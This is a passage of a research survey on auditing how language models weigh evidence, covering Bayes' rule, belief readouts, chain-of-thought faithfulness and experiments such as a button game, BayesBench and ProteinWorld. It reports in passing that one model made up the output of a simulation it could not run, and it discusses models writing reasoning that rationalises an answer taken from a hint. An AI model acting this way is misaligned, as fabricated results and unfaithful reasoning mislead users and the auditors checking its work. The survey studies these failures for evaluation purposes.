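# Auditing how language models combine evidence across reasoning steps

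## Combining evidence and what an audit would check

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. People now ask these models questions that no single fact settles, such as whether a patient needs a test, whether an event will happen by March, or whether a report is true. The model has to weigh several pieces of evidence against one another, and many current models write out long reasoning before they give a probability or a verdict. An audit tries to reconstruct how the model combined the evidence and to check the result against probability theory, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a given degree of confidence.

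Researchers in this area use a model's "belief" to mean the probability the model gives to a claim under a stated way of measuring it. The term implies nothing about inner experience.

### Bayes' rule as multiplication and as addition

Suppose a water company wants to know whether a buried pipe is leaking. One in five calls about such pipes turns out to be a real leak, so the probability is 20% before anyone looks at this pipe. This starting probability is called the prior. The company then gets three separate pieces of evidence, or cues. A pressure gauge shows a drop, which happens six times as often with leaking pipes as with sound ones. A maintenance log records low pressure, and such entries are twice as common for leaking pipes. The ground above the pipe is dry, which is half as common over a leak. The probability after the evidence is called the posterior.

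The figures 6, 2 and 0.5 are likelihood ratios. Each is the probability of the cue if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that only the ratio matters for the inference. A drop in the gauge is equally strong evidence of a leak whether it occurs for 60% of leaking pipes and 10% of sound ones, or for 6% and 1%.

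The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the rule in this form:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

With three cues, the odds are 0.25 × 6 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

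Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey of the idea, states the result as initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds, where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. (In more general cases he speaks of a Bayes factor.) Alan Turing used the same quantity for codebreaking in 1941 and measured it in bans, which are logarithms to base 10. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, is in Good's view about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. In those units the pipe looks like this:

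| Stage | Change in decibans | Log-odds in decibans | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | −6.0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Gauge (ratio 6) | +7.8 | +1.8 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Log entry (ratio 2) | +3.0 | +4.8 | 3 | 75% |
| Dry ground (ratio 0.5) | −3.0 | +1.8 | 1.5 | 60% |

The log-odds scale matters to an audit because percentage points are a poor measure of how much a cue counted. Good illustrates this with two shifts of equal size. Raising a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 3, while raising it from 3/4 to certainty takes infinitely strong evidence. The gauge reading raises a 20% prior by 40 points but would raise a 90% prior by only 8, even though its weight is 7.8 decibans in both cases.

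Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent of one another among leaking pipes and also among sound ones. Suppose the clerk filled in the maintenance log by copying the gauge. The log entry then adds nothing to the gauge reading, so its ratio should be 1, and the odds come to 0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 43%. A model that still multiplies by 2 is double counting the gauge reading. Here the mistake raises the probability of a leak to 60%, changing the answer from "probably sound" to "probably leaking".

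Good also suggests a way for people to check their own judgment, and the method works for machines with little change. A person judges the odds on all the evidence at once, then judges them on part of the evidence and multiplies by a separately judged factor for the rest. The two results should be equal, and if they are not, at least one of the judgments must change.

### Four questions about one answer

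A language model given the pipe problem might write down the 20% prior and the ratios 6, 2 and 0.5, then state a probability of 80%. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4, from that prior takes a combined ratio of 16, but the written ratios multiply to 6, so the answer doesn't follow from the written steps. The model may have made a mistake or guessed. It may also have combined the cues correctly but started from a prior of 40% that it never wrote down, since 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying those odds by 6 gives exactly 80%. A reader can't tell from the text which of these happened.

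An auditor of this answer would check whether the cues have the right weights, whether the model combined them correctly, whether the written calculation describes what actually produced the answer, and whether the final probability is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. A model can pass any of these checks and fail another, so a single judgment about whether it "reasons well" can't replace them.

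A model that multiplies 6, 2 and 0.5 without accounting for the clerk having copied the gauge does the arithmetic correctly, but its estimate is 17 points too high. A model can also reach the right answer with wrong weights. If the three cues are independent and the model assigns them ratios of 3, 2 and 1, it still arrives at 60%, because those ratios also multiply to 6. Two of the three weights are wrong, but the errors cancel. They would show up on a pipe where only the gauge reading is available, because the model would give 43% instead of 60%. A correct final number is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, unless the auditor varies the cues.

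Combining evidence correctly depends partly on coherence, which means that a model's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability. An auditor can test coherence using only the model's own numbers, but that test cannot show whether the numbers are accurate. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring how far models give way to users' opinions, checks both. It computes the posterior that follows from a model's own prior and likelihoods and compares this with the posterior the model gives. Then it replaces the prior with a calibrated one and computes the target again. The likelihoods can stay the same, since they are conditional on the claim and do not depend on how probable the claim was. A model that starts from 40%, uses the right likelihood ratios and ends at 80% passes the first comparison. If the calibrated prior is 20%, however, the target drops to 60%, below the model's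 answer.

Coherence also requires that a model's current belief equal the average of the beliefs it expects to reach after the next observation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) presents this martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning. Another demand is that a model's probabilities match its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) separates this from obeying the probability axioms, and points out that a decision maker could truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

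Calibration has to be measured over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the pipes it gives a 60% chance of leaking will turn out to leak. A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding where to dig. For example, if one call in five is a real leak, a model that ignores every cue and answers 20% each time is perfectly calibrated. A model can also reason well and still be badly calibrated. If a hard winter doubles the share of real leaks to two in five, pipes with these three cues now leak 80% of the time, but a model that still starts from 20% will keep answering 60%.

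The remaining issue is faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that an engineer "would put it at 60%", and the model adopts that number, then writes a calculation that leads to it. The text could be identical to that of a model that actually calculated the answer. Checking that an answer fits its reasoning is still useful, and *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes how to do it. The paper counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can trace a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer. Failures include reasoning reversal, where the answer contradicts the reasoning's conclusion, and perfunctory reasoning, which is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer. Training can make such mismatches more common. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Language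 Models* (2025) reports that models which handle both images and text contradicted their own reasoning more often after a common form of reinforcement learning, as judged by a second model. A consistency check can show that the text is an incomplete or wrong account of the answer, but it can't confirm that the account is faithful, so it would miss the model's reliance on the engineer's 60%.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gives a more direct reason for caution. It examined questions on which the same model gave opposite answers under two conditions, and compared the reasoning after removing the parts that credited the answer to a source. The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind identical answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed along with its answer, though some of the other models had very few reversals to compare. The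 result is suggestive, but textual similarity can miss small changes that matter. In the pipe example, changing a single written "2" to a "1" moves the answer from 60% to 43% and leaves almost every other word in place.

### How a language model gets to a number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) describes the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the softmax function:

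$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No" is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so that difference is a log-odds in natural logarithms. A difference of 0.41 in favour of "Yes" gives odds of 1.5, the same as the 60% probability in the pipe example.

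A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use its chain of thought as scratch paper, and sometimes it clearly does. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of coin tosses and asked for estimates. When they reasoned first, three of the models wrote down the number of heads and tails, added the new tosses and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted.

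A model's written reasoning does not necessarily determine its answer. The answer may also draw on activations, the internal numerical states the model computes as it processes text, in ways that the written steps don't show. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies for the view that reasoning traces can diverge from a model's internal processes and need not describe the procedure it applied.

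### Ways of reading a belief

Researchers can't observe a model's belief about the pipe directly, so they infer it through a readout. The four main readouts are token probabilities, a number the model states, an answer forced before the model finishes reasoning, and a probe on the activations.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of how likely a model considers an answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses them in an animal guessing game. The model must reply "Yes" or "No" to whether a candidate fits all the previous questions and answers, and the researchers rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1. Rescaling can hide how unlikely both replies were. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.02, the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 60%, although 95% of the original probability lies on other replies. For this reason, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action*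 (2026) reports coverage, the total probability of valid answers among the five most likely tokens, and excludes cases with coverage below 0.90 from any analysis that needs the full distribution. For a number that takes two tokens, such as "60", the same paper multiplies the probability of "6" by the probability of "0" given "6". It counts "6" alone as an answer only if the reply ends there.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) gives separate names to four quantities to avoid confusing them: the probability of the next token, the probability of a whole phrase, a probability the model writes as text, and the posterior that the evidence supports. For example, a model may have a 90% probability of writing "60%".

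Asking the model for a number is simpler. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that this method works on commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable and lets the model reason first. It also cites earlier research which found that chat models' stated numbers are often better calibrated than their token likelihoods. The drawback is that the number comes without a breakdown and may vary from one sample to the next.

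*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how well a single stated probability captures a model's belief. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The requests included direct questions about probability, practical decisions and bets. From the replies, they inferred a single underlying degree of belief per case and tested how well it predicted replies they had held back. For the best models, one stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other replies. For weak models, it did considerably worse.

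Forced answering tracks how a model's answer changes as it reasons. The researcher cuts the reasoning off at some point and makes the model answer at once. If forced to answer after each cue, a model that handles the pipe correctly should give 60%, then 75%, then 60% again. Smolin and Wilder did something similar, but let an opening stretch of reasoning finish before asking. They sampled several such stretches for the same case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case was associated with which stretch came before them. A belief measured this way is therefore specific to both the model and the preceding text, and may differ in another run of the same model.

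A probe, the last of the four, is a small classifier that reads information from activations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical way to build one. The researchers train a probe at each layer of the model to sort statements into true, false and a third class. They use a separate set of statements to convert each probe's scores into calibrated probabilities, keep the probe from the layer with the lowest prediction error on that set, and apply it to new statements. The resulting probabilities depend on the statements used to train the probe as well as on the model.

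One reason these readouts can disagree about the same evidence is that they may draw on different computations. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, a record of 64 coin tosses. For every 10-point rise in the share of heads in the record, the model's probability for "heads" as the next token rose by about 7 points, but its answer to a question about how many heads to expect in 100 tosses rose by only about 0.2. A sentence stating the coin's rate changed the answer but hardly affected the next-token probability. An auditor with only one of these readouts would have concluded that the model ignored either the record or the statement. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model the team could run locally with both readouts working. Its answers followed the record almost one for one.

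Asking about a belief can also change it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which of two hospital workers was the doctor, given that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100%. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it had to state the shares first, but the median was 95% when it gave the posterior first. The difference is small in practice, but here the order of the questions determined whether Claude's numbers were consistent.

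How a model turns belief into a reply also matters. Someone who maximises expected value would act the same way given a threshold of 33%, a missed case that counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, or a bet at 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models acted at different levels of belief depending on which of these descriptions they received, and often held back when the action was a bet. The strongest model showed little of this. Even then, different readouts may give different numbers. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted the same update coefficient to GPT-5.2 twice, and got about 1.06 from stated probabilities and 0.80 from token probabilities, though on only 30 problems. Anyone claiming that a model "updates too little" still needs to say which readout they used. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues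 (2025) rely on token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, and concede that these may not be the beliefs a model acts on.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Readouts show what a model believes at a given moment. To find out what that belief depends on, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input, the written reasoning or the activations, and see how the answer changes. In the pipe example, if the model treats the log entry as independent evidence, deleting the entry from the prompt should lower its answer from 60% to 43%. If the answer comes from the written ratios, changing the gauge's "6" to "12" in the chain of thought and letting the model continue should raise the answer to 75%. If it stays at 60% after the second change, that is evidence that the model isn't using the written ratios, though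 not conclusive evidence, because the model may have gone back to the gauge reading, which is still in the prompt.

The same caution applies inside the model. A probe that recovers the gauge reading from the activations shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to reach its answer. A probe might recover irrelevant information equally well, such as the day of the week on which the clerk wrote the entry. Guiomar and colleagues found that activations in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, followed the round-by-round changes in belief that a model fitted to its behaviour had predicted, and they call what they found "representational correlates". Showing that the model uses this information requires changing the activations and checking how the answer responds.

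Li and colleagues took that step with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's activations. They computed it as the average difference between the activations for coin records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads. Adding it once at the end of a record shifted the next-token prediction in two 8-billion-parameter models as much as a real difference in the records would have, so the prediction uses something along that direction. The team then showed the models sixteen new tosses. At most 12% of the implanted shift remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of genuine records. A neutral passage of the same length left the implanted shift in place, so additional text alone does not explain the loss. In Qwen3.8-27B, the implanted shift persisted about as well as a genuine one. The predictions made before the new tosses did not indicate in which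 models the shift would persist.

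## Experiments where the correct probability is known at every step

The pipe problem has a correct answer because it gives the prior and every likelihood ratio. Researchers can create the same situation by inventing a small world, giving a model evidence from it one piece at a time, and comparing each answer with the exact posterior. Ignorance of an obscure fact then can't explain a wrong answer, and the experimenter can see at which step the model went wrong.

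### A game with four buttons

Guiomar and colleagues built a game with four buttons, A to D. One button gives red 90% of the time and green 10%. The other three give red or green with equal probability. A player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and sees a colour each time. The game hides up to three buttons in any round, so players can't always press the one they want. After the last round, the player has to name the button that favours red, and only this answer scores points.

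Each button starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A red is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, and a green is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. For a player who presses the same button three times and sees red, red and green, Bayes' rule gives:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that this button is the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.333 | 25% |
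| Red | 1.8 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Red | 1.8 | 1.08 | 52% |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.216 | 18% |

One green cancels most of the effect of three reds. A player who merely counts reds will get this wrong.

The researchers recruited 50 people, of whom 46 completed all 100 games. They also tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 36 model conditions with at least 1,400 games each. The strongest were 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers recorded the letter each model chose, so the study shows which button a model favoured but not what probability it would have stated.

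Even a perfect player often loses this game, because the colours can be misleading. The researchers calculated, by working backwards from the final round, that the best possible strategy wins 67.8% of games on average, ranging from 41.7% with two rounds to 83.4% with fifteen. People won about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best models.

A player can fail by pressing uninformative buttons or by misreading the colours. To separate the two, the researchers took the evidence each player had gathered and calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from it. Sampling loss is the gap between the best possible strategy and that perfect reasoner. Inference loss is the gap between the perfect reasoner and the player's actual score. In percentage points:

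| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Average of eight models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Across the eight models, high effort cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points, from about 14, but cut sampling loss by only 3.0, from about 8. Inference loss therefore also fell by a larger proportion, nearly four-fifths compared with a little over a third. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since at high effort gpt-oss-20b wrote more in each sampling round (roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens) than for the final answer (2,000 to 5,000). With extended reasoning, these models were better than people at interpreting evidence they already had but still worse at deciding what evidence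 to get.

### Memory, decisiveness and the activations

To describe the remaining mistakes, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a behavioural model to each player's choices. It starts from the change in log-probability that each round should cause and adds these changes up with unequal weights:

$$h_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} w_{t,u}\,\Delta h_u$$

Here $\Delta h_u$ is the correct update for round $u$, and a memory parameter, β, sets the weights. At β = 0 every round counts equally, as Bayes' rule requires. If β is positive, the weight is $e^{-\beta(t-u)}$, so older evidence counts less, a pattern called recency. At β = 0.2, for example, an update from five rounds ago counts 37% as much as the newest one. If β is negative, the weight is $e^{\beta(u-1)}$, so earlier evidence counts more, which is called primacy. At β = −0.2, the sixth update counts 37% as much as the first.

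The best players had values of β close to zero, and high effort usually moved models closer to zero. A second parameter, which describes how decisively a player acts on the accumulated evidence, mattered more for the final answer and alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss across models. Some weak models may therefore have tracked the evidence adequately and then picked a button almost at random, and for such models the estimate of β is unreliable.

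One fifteen-round game, for which the researchers print the model's reasoning, shows how a right answer can come from a wrong method. Applying Bayes' rule to the recorded colours gives these posteriors for the two leading buttons:

| After round | What happened | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | C gave red | 29% | 62% |
| 11 | C gave green | 58% | 24% |
| 14 | A gave red | 80% | 10% |
| 15 | A gave green | 44% | 29% |

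At low effort, gpt-oss-20b answered C, giving as its reason that C had come up red twice, although by the end C had come up red five times and green twice. At high effort, it correctly answered A. Its written reasoning chose the button with the larger share of reds, which was 3 out of 4 for A and 5 out of 7 for C. This method isn't Bayes' rule, and it fails badly in other cases. For example, it favors a button with one red in one press over a button with nine reds in ten, although the second is 22 times as likely to be the biased one. The model also calculated how often an ordinary button would produce at least as many reds, but it made an addition error and ignored the result, which pointed to C. A rule based on shares of red gives every round equal weight regardless of order, so it is compatible with a β near zero. The parameter can therefore detect fading or stubborn memory, but it can't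 establish that a model applied Bayes' rule.

The researchers then examined gpt-oss-20b's activations as it played 50 games at each effort level. They averaged the activations over the last five tokens of its reasoning in each round and trained probes to predict which button it would choose. The probes explained more than 80% of the variance at both effort levels, but a probe trained at one level failed almost completely at the other. They also examined a single game in which, like the one above, the posterior switches from C to A around round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away from the pattern typical of choosing C in round 12, passed near B, and settled near A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near C throughout, as predicted from the fitted memory parameter.

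The match is interesting, but it covers only one model and one illustrated game, and the researchers describe it as correlational. The activations also come from the very end of the reasoning, when the model may already have chosen a letter, so the probes may be detecting that choice rather than a running estimate of four probabilities.

### Coins and film ratings over many turns

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) read models' probabilities directly from the tokens for multiple-choice options, rather than inferring belief from choices as in the button game. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They repeated each question with the options in rotated positions and averaged the results, so that a preference for option "A" would not distort them. (A different benchmark of the same name, from *Emergent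 Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* by Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), covers estimates of length, location, distance and duration.)

In the simplest task a model sees 100 tosses of a coin, one per turn, and predicts the next toss after each. The coin's true rate of heads is 25%, 50% or 75%. If every rate is equally probable at the start, the correct prediction is:

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{1 + \text{heads so far}}{2 + \text{tosses so far}}$$

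With 25 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 26/102, or 25.5%. The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Larger models separated the three coins more clearly, but frequently pushed their predictions too far toward 0 or 100%. Small models often stayed too close to the middle, and could also give visibly different answers when the same tosses arrived in one prompt rather than over many turns.

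Gupta, Corona and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in an earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates on coin data, and they attributed most of the deviation to poor priors. A poor prior is a less convincing explanation for what Samanta and colleagues saw. Suppose a model starts as though it had already seen 20 tosses of a fair coin. After 25 heads in 100 real tosses, it should predict 29%, which is about four points too high and closer to 50%. Overshooting toward 0 would take an odd prior, such as one that expects coins to land almost always on the same side. Both studies used simple coins, so their different results may also come from how the predictions were read out and how the tosses were presented.

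Samanta and colleagues' second task has an exact posterior over a user's type, which is less visible than a coin's rate. The model reads 50 film ratings by a new user, with titles replaced by neutral labels, and predicts which of four types the user belongs to and how they would rate another film. The researchers scored each answer by total variation distance, the percentage of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution match the correct one. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61.4 to 45.4 for user type but rose from 28.1 to 53.0 for the predicted rating. Qwen 32B did worst on the predicted rating, at 65.7.

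The second result needs careful interpretation because, as the researchers acknowledge, the prompt gave only each user type's average rating for each film, while the reference posterior used the full distribution of ratings. A model that correctly identifies a type averaging four stars still can't know how often such users give three or five, so a confident prediction of four would score badly. Some models predicted ratings better when the researchers named the inferred type in the question, which suggests that those models weren't making full use of what they had inferred.

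BayesBench also includes social disputes and medical triage, where no exact posterior exists. The triage results resemble the coin results in one respect: even when patients described their symptoms accurately, error rates on "urgent" cases ranged from 54% to 95%, often because the models classified them as emergencies.

### Invented proteins and real calculation

None of the BayesBench probes let a model reason before it answered. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compares the same models with reasoning switched off and on, and finds that reasoning changes the result more than any other factor.

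One of its two environments is 20 Questions, played with animals. No external source gives the probability that the answer to "Does it hunt at night?" is "Yes" for an owl, so the researchers compute the reference posterior from the model's own answers to each question separately. The game therefore tests the model's coherence rather than its accuracy.

The other environment, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each world contains eight invented protein classes, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments, with made-up names so that a model can't rely on memory. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of attributes in each class and how experiment results depend on attributes. The model chooses an experiment, receives the result, and gives a probability for every class. An exact calculation from the same information gives the correct probabilities.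 The researchers ran 40 games in each environment.

They measured error with Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

Here $p$ is the correct posterior and $q$ is the model's. The measure is zero when the two agree and becomes large when a model nearly rules out a class that the evidence still supports. The researchers chose this measure because wrongly discarding a viable hypothesis is arguably the worse mistake in science.

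Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 35B) drifted far from the reference after a few experiments. In both environments, the probability they gave to the true answer fell more than 30 points below that given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

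The researchers then switched on reasoning for the three models that support it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the divergence dropped almost to zero regardless of how many experiments the model had seen. The larger Gemma model matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. In 20 Questions, the same Gemma model stayed mostly consistent with itself for up to ten questions.

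A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihoods, so the only practical way to estimate them is to simulate many random cases and count the outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without prompting. When it couldn't run code, it either used crude approximations or made up the output of a simulation. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. Someone auditing only the logic of the written reasoning would have missed the made-up output, because the text set up the right model and named the right method.

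A model in ProteinWorld sees every earlier result each time it answers, so it can recompute the posterior from scratch instead of updating its previous one. The good results therefore show that a model can calculate accurately from a full record, but not that it could retain a belief without seeing the evidence again.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant

Reasoning and code let a model do the calculation explicitly, but a group at Google tried to train models to give good answers without calculating explicitly. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user for five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences are fixed but hidden from the assistant, which learns after each round which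 flight the user wanted.

The reference is a program called the Bayesian assistant, which keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences and raises the probability of the sets that would explain the user's choice. It reached 81% accuracy by the final round. Untrained language models did much worse, and many stopped improving after a single round. Human participants improved more than most models but also did worse than the program.

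The researchers trained models on two kinds of example. In "oracle" teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user wants. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the flight the Bayesian assistant would have guessed, which is often wrong in early rounds. Bayesian teaching worked better despite these errors, probably because the Bayesian assistant's guesses follow from evidence available to the model, while the oracle's choices depend on information the model doesn't have. Models trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping.

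Agreement in behaviour does not show what the models learned. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained models, mainly versions of Gemma 2 9B, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The Bayes-trained version made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, and the oracle-trained version did so in 69%, where chance would give one-third. Probes could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from both versions, more accurately from the Bayes-trained one.

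To test whether the models used these estimates, the researchers replaced part of the activations with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not change. The Bayes-trained model scored 77% on this balanced measure, and the oracle-trained model scored 52%, close to chance. A random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 token positions, because changing a single place did nothing.

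In a further test, each model's decoded beliefs were fed into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant by 2 points for the Bayes-trained model and by 9 for the oracle-trained one. The Bayes-trained model was therefore already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. That conclusion depends on the probes, which may recover a belief imperfectly when it is spread over many positions.

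The team also tested whether the Bayes-trained model updates round by round or combines all the evidence at the end. They blocked parts of its attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only combine the rounds at the end, and to 56% when it could only pass a belief from one round to the next. This exploratory result suggests that the model does something closer to combining all the evidence at the end, though both restrictions lowered agreement.

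### The same evidence in a different order

Because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, the order of independent observations can't affect the final posterior. In the button game, a button's probability starts at 25%. It moves to 37.5%, 52% and then 18% if the observations are red, red, green, and to 6%, 11% and then 18% if they are green, red, red. An auditor can therefore shuffle the evidence and check whether the model's final probability changes, even without knowing the correct value.

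People often fail this test. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites Hogarth and Einhorn's classic finding that people may overweight early or late evidence, depending on the sequence.

Results for language models are mixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues reordered the first four rounds of the flight task and found no significant change in accuracy for either trained model. Comparing accuracy is a lenient test, since a model could change its answers for many users and still get the same number right.

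Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed GPT, Llama and Qwen models a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and asked them to predict the rest without written reasoning. They compared the models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that maintains an exact posterior over curves. Given the same points, the Gaussian process always ended in the same state, but the language models could end in different ones. The models' confidence, measured by token probabilities, also tended to dip and then recover, and the dip came earlier when the most informative points came first. A dip is not necessarily a mistake, since an observation that conflicts with earlier ones should lower confidence, but ending in different states after the same observations is harder to defend.

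Two further studies found that models favour what they read first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among otherwise identical neutral items. The evidence moved the stated probability more when it came first, in two versions of a model called Ibis0 and in both modes of Qwen3.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small model, Gemma 4-e4b, two documents that recommended different answers. She swapped both the order of the documents and the answer each one recommended, to cancel out any preference for a particular word. The model favoured the first document in all ten test conditions. Moving a document from second to first multiplied the odds of its answer by between 1.4 and 5.9, depending on the wording. On the scale used for the pipe problem, that is 1.5 to 7.7 decibans,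 so at most, order had as much effect as the pressure gauge. When labels such as "official guideline" or "team update" competed with order, the labels had about four times as much effect. The study used only 13 pairs of words, and because it has no correct posterior, it measures a bias and not the total error.

### From toy worlds to real questions

Most of these tasks give the model a list of hypotheses and observations that are independent once the truth is fixed, and several also state the likelihoods. In ordinary use, a model has to supply the likelihoods itself, notice when the true explanation isn't on the list, and recognise when two reports repeat the same source. ProteinWorld shows that a model can calculate well from stated probabilities, but such a model may still choose poor probabilities when none are given. The range of toy worlds tested is also limited. Guiomar and colleagues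 tested a single setting, with four buttons and rates of 90% and 50%, and warn that other settings could change the effect of reasoning.

The correct probability quickly becomes debatable as tasks get more realistic. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what cards a poker opponent might hold. They computed one posterior from the visible cards alone and another from both the cards and the opponent's betting. Across 1,084 answers, the model's beliefs were slightly closer to the first, and it badly neglected base rates. But the second posterior is correct only if its assumptions about the opponent's strategy are correct. If they are wrong, a model that discounts the betting could be more accurate.

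Samanta and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Tsvilodub and colleagues examined Google models of similar age. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both released in 2026, also failed at ProteinWorld when they had to answer immediately, but succeeded when they could reason. The older results therefore probably still apply to systems that return a probability without working it out, but they are a poor guide to models that reason at length or run code. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so the near-exact results in ProteinWorld are more likely to understate what those models can do with stated probabilities when they reason or run code. There is less reason to be confident that they can choose which evidence to collect, because high effort reduced GPT-5's loss on that task by less than one point.

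## Experiments with several cues, including reports that share a source

A question about a real pipe wouldn't come with likelihood ratios, but an auditor can measure the ratio a model gives a cue by deleting that cue from the prompt. If the model's odds halve without the maintenance log entry, the model was giving the entry a ratio of 2. It is harder to determine whether 2 is the right ratio, because that depends on where the entry came from.

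### Weighting noisy measurements

Some cues are measurements of a quantity, and then the weight of a cue is its share in the final estimate. Suppose two people measure how deep the pipe lies. One makes errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the other with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If their errors are independent and neither person is biased, the most accurate weighted average gives each measurement a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

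$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

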